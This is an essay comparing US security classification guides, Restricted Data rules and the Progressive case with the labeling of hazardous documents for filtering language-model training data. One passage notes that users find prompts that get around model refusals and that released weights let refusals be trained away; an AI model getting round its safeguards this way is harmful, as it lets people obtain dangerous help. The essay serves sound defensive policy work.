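# Security classification guides as a model for labeling hazardous documents consistently

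## How the United States labels secrets and why training-data filters need labels

A security classification guide is a United States government document that lists, topic by topic, which facts about a program are secret, how secret each one is, why, and for how long. A guide to a missile program might have one entry for the missile's maximum range and another for the name of a contractor. Few officials have the authority to decide that something is secret, but many people write documents that mention those secrets. Agencies write guides so that all these people mark the same fact the same way.

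Developers of large language models face a similar problem. Some want to exclude documents from training data that would teach a model to help people cause mass harm, for example by explaining how to make a pathogen spread more easily. They need experts to label documents as hazardous or harmless, and the labels are of little use if two experts label the same document differently. The government has been trying to get consistent labels for much longer and on a much larger scale, and inspectors, appeal panels and critics have left a public record of the results.

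### The two legal bases of secrecy

Most official secrecy in the United States is based on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which prescribes a uniform system for classifying, safeguarding and declassifying national security information. Classifying information here means deciding that it needs protection from disclosure and marking it accordingly.

The main exception is nuclear weapons information. Its secrecy comes from a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Lauren Harper noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). This information, called Restricted Data, is secret because of its subject, and no official has to decide that it is.

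Everything else requires a decision. Under Obama's order, information may become classified only if four conditions hold:

1. The person deciding is an original classification authority, meaning an official with the power to decide for the first time that a piece of information is secret.
2. The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight categories. These include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, scientific matters relating to national security, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.
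4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The fourth condition is the most interesting one for anyone writing labeling rules. An official can't classify a document just because it makes them uneasy, and must be able to say what harm its release would cause. It is unclear how much this restrains officials in practice. Harper considers "damage to the national security" a vague phrase, and wants Congress to set up a task force to define it strictly. The State Department and the CIA work under the same order, but she points out that the State Department will sometimes approve a document for release and the CIA will insist that it stay secret.

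The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. The official who classifies information sets a date or event at which the classification lapses. If the official cannot identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. The order makes narrow exceptions to the time limit, such as for information that would reveal a confidential human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

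### Three levels, defined by expected damage

An official who decides to classify something must also choose a level. There are three, and they differ only in how much damage one could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure:

- **Confidential:** damage to the national security.
- **Secret:** serious damage.
- **Top Secret:** exceptionally grave damage.

These definitions include no figures or worked examples to distinguish serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so two careful officials could agree on what a disclosure would cause and still choose different levels.

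Under Obama's order, an official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information should leave it unclassified, and one who has significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one. A default in either direction should make labels more consistent, because two people who are both unsure will choose the same label. It doesn't help when two people are each confident and disagree.

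Some information falls below all three levels but still needs protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The government handles it through a separate program for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI).

### Who decides and who applies the decision

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. The authority to make it belongs only to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials with a written delegation. Agencies report these delegations to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a National Archives body that issues binding directives on classification and inspects agencies' programs.

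According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of original classification authority in fiscal 2024, with 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. That is a small number for a whole government, and it probably overstates how many people use the authority. Inspectors found several holders at one agency who had not made a classification decision in more than ten years, and four at another who had made none in nearly fifteen. ISOO concluded that many holders do not need the authority.

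Derivative classification comes after the original decision to classify information. A derivative classifier marks a new document by following a classification guide or carrying over the markings from source documents. This doesn't require original classification authority, and staff with a security clearance can generally do it. Obama's order requires derivative classifiers to put their name or another identifier on each marking, list their sources where there are several, and take training at least once every two years.

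Suppose an official decides that the detection range of a new radar is Secret for ten years and records the decision in the guide. A year later, an engineer mentions the range in a test report, so the engineer finds the entry, marks the paragraph Secret and cites the guide. The engineer does not have to estimate the damage to national security, because the official has already done that. But the engineer still has to judge whether a sentence reveals the range. This is easy if the sentence states the range in kilometers, but harder if it gives the transmitter's power and the antenna's size, from which a specialist could work out the range.

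Derivative decisions outnumbered original ones by more than 800 to one in 2017, according to ISOO figures cited by Harper, which show 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones. Both counts are rough, and they are the last government-wide counts ISOO published, because the data from agencies were so poor. Still, a gap this wide leaves little doubt that the quality of the labels depends mostly on people who apply other people's decisions. This is why Obama's order requires agencies with original classification authority to prepare guides, with the stated aim of "proper and uniform" derivative classification. An official authorized to classify at the guide's highest level must personally approve each guide in writing.

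People who think a marking is wrong can challenge it. The final appeal within the executive branch is to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor.

### Whether the order is still in force

The order is almost seventeen years old and appears to still be in force in December 2026. The staff of the National Security Council began a review of the system in June 2022, but ISOO reported that it had produced no new policies by the end of 2024. Overclassification, which means classifying information that does not meet the standard, or classifying it at too high a level or for too long, has since become a target of the President's Management Agenda, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs. The Public Interest Declassification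 Board, which advises the President and Congress, was still studying structural reform when it reported to Congress in May 2026. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) does not mention a replacement order, and Harper still treated the existing one as the governing text in September 2026. A president could replace the order at any time without asking Congress, so its details are less settled than those of the Atomic Energy Act.

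As of December 4, 2026, the most recent annual report announced on ISOO's blog was the one for fiscal 2024, published in September 2025. The count of 1,661 is therefore the latest available, though it describes a year that ended more than two years ago.

### Why developers filter text before training

A language model first learns to predict the text in a pretraining corpus, a very large collection drawn mostly from the internet, books and scientific papers. In the process it picks up much of what the text contains, including any material on nerve agents or the engineering of viruses. Developers usually then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this mostly changes what the model outputs and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. Users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the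 model), anyone with modest computing resources can train the refusals away.

Filtering the corpus is an attempt to deal with the problem earlier. If the model is never trained on the hazardous documents, a clever prompt or further training should have less to bring out. This defense is incomplete, since a capable model may infer some of the missing content from what remains, and a user can always paste a document into the conversation. But it doesn't depend on the model refusing, and several developers have tried it.

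A corpus can contain billions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers sort them with a text classifier, a machine-learning model that assigns labels to text. They typically train the classifier on examples that people have already given a hazard label, which records whether the document would help a model assist in causing mass harm. They need a second set of labeled documents, which the classifier has not seen, to test it. Keyword lists need less labeling but are crude. A list that flags a protocol for growing anthrax will also flag a newspaper story about the 2001 anthrax letters, and developers still need labeled documents to measure how often this happens.

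### What inconsistent labels do to a filter

Of two virologists labeling review articles on how influenza spreads between mammals, one might mark them hazardous because they gather scattered methods in one place, while the other marks them harmless because each method is in a textbook. A text classifier trained on near-identical articles with opposite labels can do no better than give them all a middling score. Whether the articles stay in the corpus then depends on where the developer sets the cutoff, which neither virologist was considering.

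Consistent differences between labelers are worse than occasional mistakes, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel out over many examples. If a strict expert labels all the chemistry documents and a lenient one labels all the biology documents, their differences don't cancel out, and the text classifier learns the difference in strictness as if it were a real difference between the fields.

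Bad labels also distort measurements of the filter's performance. Suppose a test set has 100 documents labeled hazardous, but 20 of them are harmless. A perfect filter would flag only the other 80, and the developer would conclude that it misses a fifth of the dangerous material. The developer might then loosen the cutoff so that the filter flags more documents, even though the error is in the labels.

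A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are actually hazardous. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of hazardous documents in the whole collection.

If a collection of one million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, the base rate is 0.1%. A filter that flags 900 of the 1,000 has a recall of 90%. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless documents, or 9,990, it flags 10,890 documents in total, and its precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. More than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless. With a base rate of 10% and the same error rates, the filter's precision would be about 91%.

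Losing 1% of the harmless text could make a model noticeably worse at medicine, because the mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. They will tend to fall on ordinary microbiology, toxicology and chemistry, which read most like the hazardous documents. The government makes both kinds of error too, when it leaves a secret unmarked (a failure of recall) or overclassifies information (a failure of precision).

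The same arithmetic applies to the people doing the labeling. A random sample of 1,000 documents from this collection would contain, on average, one hazardous document. If an expert wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as hazardous, the sample will produce about ten false alarms. Developers can avoid this by selecting documents that already look suspicious, which raises the base rate. But many of those documents will be borderline, and written guidance matters most for these because experts are most likely to disagree about them.

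### Controlling readers and controlling what a model learns

Secrecy labels control who may read a document, whereas hazard labels control what a model learns from text that anyone may already read. This difference limits almost every lesson one might draw from comparing them.

The second condition in Obama's order excludes some hazardous documents. If a university laboratory abroad publishes its own work on a dangerous virus, no official can classify that work under the order, because the United States government neither owns nor controls it. The work may well be in a pretraining corpus, and it is just the kind of document that a hazard label is for.

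A classification official asks what damage would follow if the information got out. A published paper is already out, so the expert labeling it has to ask how much more harm people could do with a model that had learned from it than with a library and a search engine. That may be harder to answer, since it depends on what the model can do with the rest of its training.

Mistakes also have different consequences in the two systems. When an official overclassifies a report, citizens and other agencies lose access to it. When an expert wrongly marks a paper as hazardous, people can still read it, but the model is less competent and less useful to those who rely on it. If an official fails to classify a secret and it is published, it usually can't be made secret again. A developer who finds a missed hazardous document can remove it before training the next model, but any model already trained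 on it has learned from it, and that model can't be recalled if its weights are public.

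## Writing a classification guide

An official writes a classification guide by going through a program fact by fact, deciding which disclosures would cause damage, and recording each decision as a guide topic, an entry that names a specific fact or kind of fact. How well the guide works depends on how much judgment its entries leave to the people who apply them.

### What every guide must contain

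ISOO sets the minimum contents of a guide in section 2001.15 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which binds all executive agencies. Some of the requirements are administrative: a guide has to give its subject, a contact for questions, the date of issue or last review, and any special handling instructions. The other five record what the official decided:

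1. The original classification authority responsible, by name and position or by a personal identifier.
2. The elements of information that need protection, stated precisely. An element is a fact or kind of fact, such as a missile's range.
3. The level of each element. Where it is useful, the guide should list unclassified elements too.
4. A concise reason, which must at least cite one of the eight categories in Obama's order.
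5. A date or event on which the secrecy ends, or an approved exemption.

Consistent labels depend mostly on the guide defining each element of information precisely and assigning it a level, because a derivative classifier compares sentences with those entries. A reason helps when a sentence falls just outside the wording of an entry, but the required reason can be very general. A guide complies if it cites "military plans, weapons systems, or operations," which would cover a large part of what the Pentagon does. The official who makes the classification decision doesn't have to write down the expected damage at the time, but must be able to do so later if someone challenges the decision or seeks access to the information.

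Some real entries come from the 2014 guide of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The office released it with limited redactions after a Freedom of Information Act request. Aftergood (2016), in *ODNI Classification Guide Released*, quoted these three:

- The existence of the office: Unclassified.
- The fact that its headquarters is in the Liberty Crossing compound in Tysons Corner, Virginia: Unclassified.
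- The names and abbreviations of its locations in the Washington area, "both overt and covert": Secret.

An entry on the office's existence stops a nervous employee from marking a harmless memo as classified. The two entries on locations are harder to apply together. Tysons Corner is in the Washington area, so an employee who mentions Liberty Crossing has named one of the office's locations there. One entry makes that mention Unclassified, and the other, read literally, makes it Secret. The drafters presumably meant to protect the full list and treat the headquarters as an exception, but the employee has to work that out.

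### From expected harm to a list of facts

The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), which replaced a 2013 manual, divides the drafting into thirteen steps. The early steps are mostly research. The writer checks that the information is eligible for classification, then searches an index of existing guides so that two programs don't give the same fact different classification levels. Next, the writer finds out what is already known about the subject, including what has been published in the United States and abroad and what other countries know but have not published.

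The writer then asks which facts give the United States an advantage. The manual has several pages of questions for this, and the ones about lead time are particularly useful. How much sooner could the program have reached its goal if its staff had known the details at the start? Which details would have saved the most time? Suppose a rival country is building its own version of a new American radar. Knowing that the radar exists would save it almost no time, knowing which type of antenna works might save it months, and having the signal-processing software might save it years. The writer can then protect the software and leave most of the rest unclassified.

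The writer then decides the reason, level and duration of classification for each element, and checks whether any unclassified element needs protection as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The writer consults subject experts and likely users while drafting, then coordinates with other organizations that hold similar information. If two offices classify similar information at different levels, the officials responsible in both offices have to know about the difference, and both guides have to address it.

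Levels are the hardest part to make repeatable, because Obama's order distinguishes them only by adjectives. The Department of Defense adds a table of typical consequences. The table suggests Confidential if a disclosure would leave an organization unable to perform one or more of its primary functions, Secret if it could no longer perform a significant proportion of them, and Top Secret if the loss would be catastrophic. Loss of life appears only under Top Secret. The table is more helpful than the order, but some of its distinctions are still matters of degree. For instance, compromising "significant" scientific developments suggests Secret, while releasing state-of-the-art developments "vital to national security" suggests Top Secret.

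Nearly twenty years earlier, the U.S. Army's intelligence staff attempted something similar. Its 2006 *Standardized Methodology for Making Classification Decisions* called the official damage terms "subjective" and offered checklists to go with them. Drafters run every eligible element through the checklists for all three levels and choose the highest level that fits. Some of the criteria are fairly concrete. Battlefield information, for example, belongs at Secret if losing it would cause a tactical disadvantage and at Top Secret if the disadvantage would be strategic. Others only replace one subjective term with another, and two careful groups could easily disagree about them. Information belongs at Confidential if its loss could "threaten" the country's international position, at Secret if the loss would "weaken" it, and at Top Secret if the loss would "significantly weaken" it.

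The checklists can also lead drafters to choose higher levels. If an element meets more than one criterion for Confidential, drafters are to consider Secret, and if it meets more than one for Secret, they are to consider Top Secret. But under Obama's later order, officials who have significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

The Army's advice about how people use guides is less dated. The Army warned that engineers and testers seldom read the introductory pages and often skip notes outside the main table, which leads to inconsistent markings. Drafters should put any qualification in a remarks column beside the entry it affects. The drafting group should include at least the program manager, operators, and security, counterintelligence, engineering and logistics staff. It should also keep a separate record of the reasons for each decision. The Army suggested that entries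 distinguish between the fact that something exists, general details about it and technical details.

The 2025 manual puts some of the reasoning into the guide itself. Under each classified element, the writer adds three short statements: why the information is valuable, what damage its disclosure would do, and what people can say about the subject without revealing anything secret. In one of the manual's examples, exposing an intelligence agency's secret relationship with a partner could jeopardize that relationship, but an employee may still write that the agency has both classified and unclassified relationships. A safe sentence like this should make people less likely to mark the whole subject secret.

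### Rewriting a vague topic

The Department of Defense warns that if an entry has too little detail, derivative classifiers will make their own interpretations and may classify too much or too little. Writers therefore must not give a range of levels, such as "U-S" for Unclassified to Secret, or use the phrase "at a minimum." If the right level depends on the details, the writer must list each version of the element separately.

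Consider a guide to the new radar with this vague entry: "Radar performance information: Unclassified to Secret, depending on sensitivity." A drafter could replace it with these:

- The radar's existence, its purpose, and the statement that it can detect aircraft "beyond 200 kilometers": Unclassified.
- Its measured or calculated maximum detection range, whether as a number or on a map or chart: Secret until December 1, 2036. Reason: weapons systems.
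- Transmitter power without antenna size, or antenna size without transmitter power: Unclassified.
- Transmitter power and antenna size in the same document: Secret until December 1, 2036. Reason: weapons systems, because a specialist could calculate the range from the two figures.

The table shows the labels that a cautious and a lenient employee might give four documents under the vague entry, and the label each document gets under the new entries.

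| Document | Vague entry, cautious employee | Vague entry, lenient employee | Precise entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release with the phrase "beyond 200 kilometers" | Secret | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Test report with the measured range | Secret | Confidential | Secret |
| Repair manual with transmitter power only | Confidential | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Engineering drawings with power and antenna size, but no range | Unclassified | Unclassified | Secret |

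The cautious employee would now clear the press release and the repair manual, and the lenient one would raise the test report to Secret. The two employees already agreed about the drawings, but both were wrong because neither thought of a drawing as performance information. The drafters caught this because they asked what a specialist could work out from each fact.

The new entries don't cover every case. For example, the repair manual might include a photograph of a technician standing next to the antenna, which would let a reader estimate the antenna's size. Someone would have to notice this and get the guide changed. A precise entry can also be wrong. If the range can't be calculated from those two figures, everyone who follows the guide will overclassify the drawings in the same way.

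A precise guide also creates a security risk because it lists the facts that matter most. The U.S. Army dropped a "critical elements" section from its recommended format partly because an adversary who obtained a guide could use it to find a program's most important secrets. The Department of Defense does not authorize the public release of even its unclassified guides, and it allows offices to protect them as controlled unclassified information (CUI) because the combined entries may reveal something critical.

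### What inspectors found in nine guides

Agencies often don't meet even the minimum requirements. In fiscal 2024, ISOO inspected nine guides from the Commerce and State departments and from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research. Its inspectors reviewed each guide line by line, using a standard scoring rubric that the office introduced in 2019. They found only one guide without a deficiency. Of the nine:

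- two did not list the appropriate original classification authority or lacked a signature;
- two did not give a level for each element;
- one did not properly specify dates or events for declassification;
- three did not give specific reasons, or were not authoritative enough and left the decision to the user.

Nine guides from three organizations are too few to show how common these faults are across the government. The faults also differ in how much they affect consistency. A missing signature is a serious legal defect, but two employees could still apply the guide in the same way. If an entry has no classification level, each employee has to choose one, and they may choose differently.

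Leaving the decision to the user is worse. ISOO counted this fault together with missing reasons, so it may have affected fewer than three of the guides, but it defeats the purpose of having a guide. Suppose an entry requires test results to be classified "if their release would harm the program." An engineer using the guide has to estimate the harm, which was the official's job. The engineer has no legal authority to make an original classification decision and probably doesn't know what foreign governments have already learned about the program. A colleague may reach the opposite conclusion, and a reviewer can't show that either of them misapplied the guide, since the entry left the decision to their judgment. Both documents will cite the same guide, so their markings will look more consistent than they are.

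### A written standard for pathogen data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, proposed a written standard for data that could give AI models dangerous biological abilities. They had in mind mainly models that learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, rather than chatbots that learn from prose. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) depend on what the data could teach a model:

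| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) |
| BDL-2 | Properties such as host range, environmental stability and evasion of detection, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
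| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, in families likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion compared with known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics |

Access controls would become stricter with each level. Anyone could use data at BDL-0, which covers the vast majority of biological data, while users would have to pass screening before using BDL-4 data. The proposal covers only newly created data. Policymakers would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly can save lives.

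There is some evidence that this kind of data matters. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting related sequences held out of training. These results support controlling viral data in general, but they don't show where to set the boundaries between levels.

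The levels meet some of the requirements for a classification guide. Each definition includes the ability that the data could give a model, so the reason for each restriction is clear. But nobody yet has the authority to settle disputes about the definitions. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board. Under their proposal, researchers would make the first decision about their own data, and committees would review it. The outbreak exemption works somewhat like a declassification event. Otherwise the restrictions have no end date, though the board would revisit the rules regularly.

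The elements are the weakest part of the proposal. Every level above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn something. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize earlier US policies on risky research for using the same phrase, which they consider too vague for consistent decisions. Laboratory tests of features that make a virus more transmissible are examples for both BDL-3 and BDL-4. The choice between them depends partly on whether a virus family is likely to infect humans or likely to cause a human pandemic, and no list of either kind exists. As it stands, the proposal has the same problem as a guide that leaves the decision to its users. Bloomfield and colleagues call it preliminary and acknowledge that someone still has to specify the virus families, data types and quantities for each level.

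They also acknowledge a more basic uncertainty. The levels assume that a model mostly learns abilities closely related to the content of its data, so laboratory measurements of what a virus does should be more dangerous than its sequence alone. But several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will replicate and spread. If models can generalize this well, BDL-1 data could lead to abilities the framework associates with BDL-3, and its designers would have to revise it. The radar official has an easier job because engineers can calculate a range from known figures, while nobody can yet calculate what a model will learn from a dataset.

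The exclusion of existing data is probably the biggest limitation for a developer filtering a pretraining corpus today, because almost everything in the corpus already exists.

### What a guide for training documents would need

A guide for hazardous training documents should name the person or panel with the final say, and its topics should describe what is on the page. "Could help someone build a weapon" is a poor topic because every expert would have to judge the harm again. The Army distinguishes between a fact, general details and technical details. A guide using that distinction might label a mention or a general explanation of a dangerous technique harmless, and instructions complete enough to follow hazardous. Each entry would need one label, a reason, a review date and a list of similar documents that are harmless, such as news reports and safety regulations. The reason should describe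 how much time or expertise the document could save someone trying to cause mass harm. The guide would also need a default label for doubtful cases, a rule for documents that combine harmless facts into something hazardous, and a contact for documents that no entry covers.

Developers would have to decide who may read the guide, since a precise list of the most dangerous techniques would be useful to anyone looking for them. They could publish general topics and give the detailed entries only to vetted experts, but this would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Before using the guide, they should have a few experts who did not help write it label the same borderline documents. If the experts disagree about what an entry means, the drafters should rewrite it.

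## Restricted Data and information that is secret from birth

A classification guide covers only the facts its drafters thought of. Under Obama's order, anything they missed is unclassified until an official with the right authority decides otherwise. Congress chose the opposite default for nuclear weapons, making the whole subject secret except for what the government releases piece by piece. Lawyers call this information "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret as soon as it exists, whether or not any official has seen it.

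The rule that Restricted Data is secret from birth dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, Congress kept the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, when it transferred atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. The 1954 Act kept the Restricted Data category, and the Energy Department now administers it.

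### A definition by subject

As the Department of Energy gives it in *Restricted Data*, the legal definition covers all information about:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only information that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. It doesn't mention harm, and it applies regardless of who wrote the information or whether they ever saw a secret document. Read literally, the third item covers a school textbook's account of how a nuclear power station works.

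### How the Energy Department narrows the definition

In practice much less is secret. The Energy Department narrows the definition with its classification guides and with a regulation known as Part 1045, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*. The department presumes that new information fitting the definition is secret until the director of its Office of Classification makes a decision. The director goes through four steps:

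1. Check that no prohibition applies. As under Obama's order, officials may not use secrecy to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. They also may not withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety.
2. See whether the information belongs to one of six areas that the department presumes secret or 14 that it presumes open.
3. Weigh seven criteria. These include whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help a country or a terrorist group get a nuclear weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate or the economy.
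4. Leave the information unclassified if there is still significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

"Secret until reviewed" would be a more accurate name than "born secret." The information is secret by default until a decision is made, but the director can classify it only after finding that its release would pose an "undue risk to the common defense and security." In making that decision, the director resolves doubt in favor of openness, as under Obama's order.

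The lists in the second step do much of the work. Several of the secret areas have an open neighbor:

| Presumed secret | Presumed open |
|---|---|
| Detailed designs and specifications of nuclear explosives | Generic effects of nuclear weapons |
| Details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material | General descriptions of the production processes and how they work |
| Yields of specific weapons | Dates, places and yield ranges of US nuclear tests |
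| Features of military reactors that civilian reactors don't share | Civilian power reactors, excluding uranium enrichment |

Most of these pairs separate general knowledge from technical detail, much as the Army advised drafters to do. The director can depart from the presumptions if there is a good argument for it.

The department records the results in classification guides. Derivative classifiers apply these guides only in subjects where they have expertise. If they find no guide or marked source document that covers the information, they must refer the question to the director, who has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers it and 90 days to decide the question if it doesn't. In the meantime, everyone must protect the document as Secret or higher.

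Part 1045 may not be permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made it expire after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew that rule in July 2026 after adverse comments, but Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) notes that a companion proposal with the same goal remains. The definition of Restricted Data is in the Act, so it would remain in force if the regulation lapsed.

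### Formerly Restricted Data

Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still classified. It is information that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly moved out of the Restricted Data category because it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and they can protect it adequately in the same way as national security information. Soldiers who store and move nuclear weapons, for instance, need to know where the weapons are but not how to design one.

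Formerly Restricted Data is a compromise between the Restricted Data system and the ordinary classification system. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, the government may share this information with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation. The Departments of Energy and Defense must also agree before they declassify it, and the President decides if they can't. Since 2013 they have been able to move information about weapon design back into Restricted Data. A third category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, covers information about other countries' nuclear programs and lets intelligence agencies work with it more easily.

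Nuclear information in all three categories has no expiry date, unlike information classified under Obama's order, and stays secret until an authorized person releases it.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, asked the Energy Department to verify the technical details of a draft article by Howard Morland, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." Morland was a freelance writer with an economics degree and a few undergraduate science courses. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. He had worked out a hydrogen bomb design over six months, partly by visiting weapons facilities and interviewing government employees with the department's permission.

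The department replied that a significant portion of the article was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily blocked publication on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. As far as Warren knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

The magazine argued that the information was already public. Theodore Postol, who worked at one of the department's laboratories, stated under oath that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, stated that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the manuscript. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with Bethe. He found that some of the concepts were not public, and that the article combined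 them with scattered public information into a more complete and accurate account than anyone had published. He didn't think a reader could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get one sooner.

Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, though a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He based the injunction partly on this "disparity of risk."

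The dispute also shows how experts can disagree. Warren remarked that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues. The experts disagreed about how much of the article was already public and how much harm it would do, neither of which is covered by the definition of Restricted Data. They had little reason to argue about the article's subject, which was plainly the design of atomic weapons.

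The injunction lasted about six months. While it was in force, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the library shelves at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the injunction. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, put his own deductions in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on September 16. The government dropped the case as moot. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published the article in November.

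No appeals court therefore ruled on whether the government can treat a private citizen's own work as secret from birth. Warren's decision doesn't settle the question, because he also found that publication would cause direct and immediate harm, and wrote that this would have justified an injunction even without the Act. It is unclear how he would have ruled on an article that fit the definition but looked harmless. In *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Parker (2009) treats the opinion as a continuing precedent. However, a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

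The government has used its power over private information in other cases. Secrecy News first reported that SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, was the only privately generated information ever classified under the Act. It issued a correction after the head of the Office of Classification recalled at least one other case, which involved a similar technology. Part 1045 now allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must publicly announce that the decision was made. This is a safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the information was already secret before the Secretary saw it.

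### The case for making secrecy the default

The best argument for making information secret by default is that it protects a discovery before anyone has reviewed it. Suppose a government physicist finds a much simpler way to build a bomb. If the finding is unclassified until an official reviews it, the physicist could lawfully email it to colleagues abroad that afternoon, and classifying it later would not get it back. If it is secret by default and turns out to be harmless, the usual result is a few months' delay. To show how much one idea can matter, Warren described an error that French physicists made in the late 1930s in their equations for a nuclear chain reaction. No nuclear physicist noticed it for about a year, although the missing idea now seems elementary.

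The secret-from-birth default also puts one technical authority in charge. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) describes the department's power over Restricted Data as government-wide. Other agencies must send the department their Restricted Data guides for review. If someone challenges a guide topic, the department decides, and no other agency can overrule it on bomb design. This should make labels more consistent, although every agency will repeat any mistake the department makes.

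A boundary defined by subject is also more stable than one defined by harm, because the definition is part of the Act and only Congress can change it. An engineer deciding whether to send a report for review needs to know only whether it concerns nuclear weapons or materials, and doesn't have to predict what a foreign government would do with it.

### The case against it

Critics can reply that the boundary is stable only because it is so broad. The definition covers so much harmless material that the department has had to presume that information in 14 areas is unclassified, including basic science, civilian power reactors and uranium ores. Officials make the hard decisions about the rest by weighing harm and writing guides, as they do for other secrets. On this view, making information secret by default only moves the difficult judgments to a single office.

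The most serious objection is that the law covers private ideas. While Warren was considering the injunction, Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that the government had to show only that the article fit the definition and that the magazine published it with the knowledge specified in the Act, not that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. A private researcher can therefore break the law by working out ideas from public sources, and has no good way to find out what the law prohibits. Agencies must limit the detailed guides to people who need them, and anyone who asks the department to check a draft may end up in court, as *The Progressive* did. Few people have faced this in practice, but the uncertainty could deter many more from writing about nuclear weapons.

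The last problem is slow release. The Act requires a continuous review of Restricted Data, and the department must check its guides at least every five years, but neither rule requires it to release anything. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had spent years before the Progressive case trying to get one central concept declassified because civilian fusion researchers needed it. Requesters can't appeal a refusal to ISCAP, because the department's decision is final within the executive branch. Congress has also given screening priority over speed. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires the Energy Department to check its documents containing national security information for Restricted Data before releasing them, and forbids it to apply automatic declassification where this could release Restricted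 Data.

Treating information as secret from birth makes most sense for a narrow subject in which one disclosure could do great and irreversible harm. Bomb design fits that description, but the production of nuclear energy, which the definition of Restricted Data covers equally, mostly does not.

### Whether AI output could be Restricted Data

Like Morland, a chatbot can gather scattered facts and put them together. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it worked them out from public sources. They also suggest that the weights of an openly released model could be born secret if users can extract the information from them. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, perhaps only the outputs would be secret, because the company can filter them.

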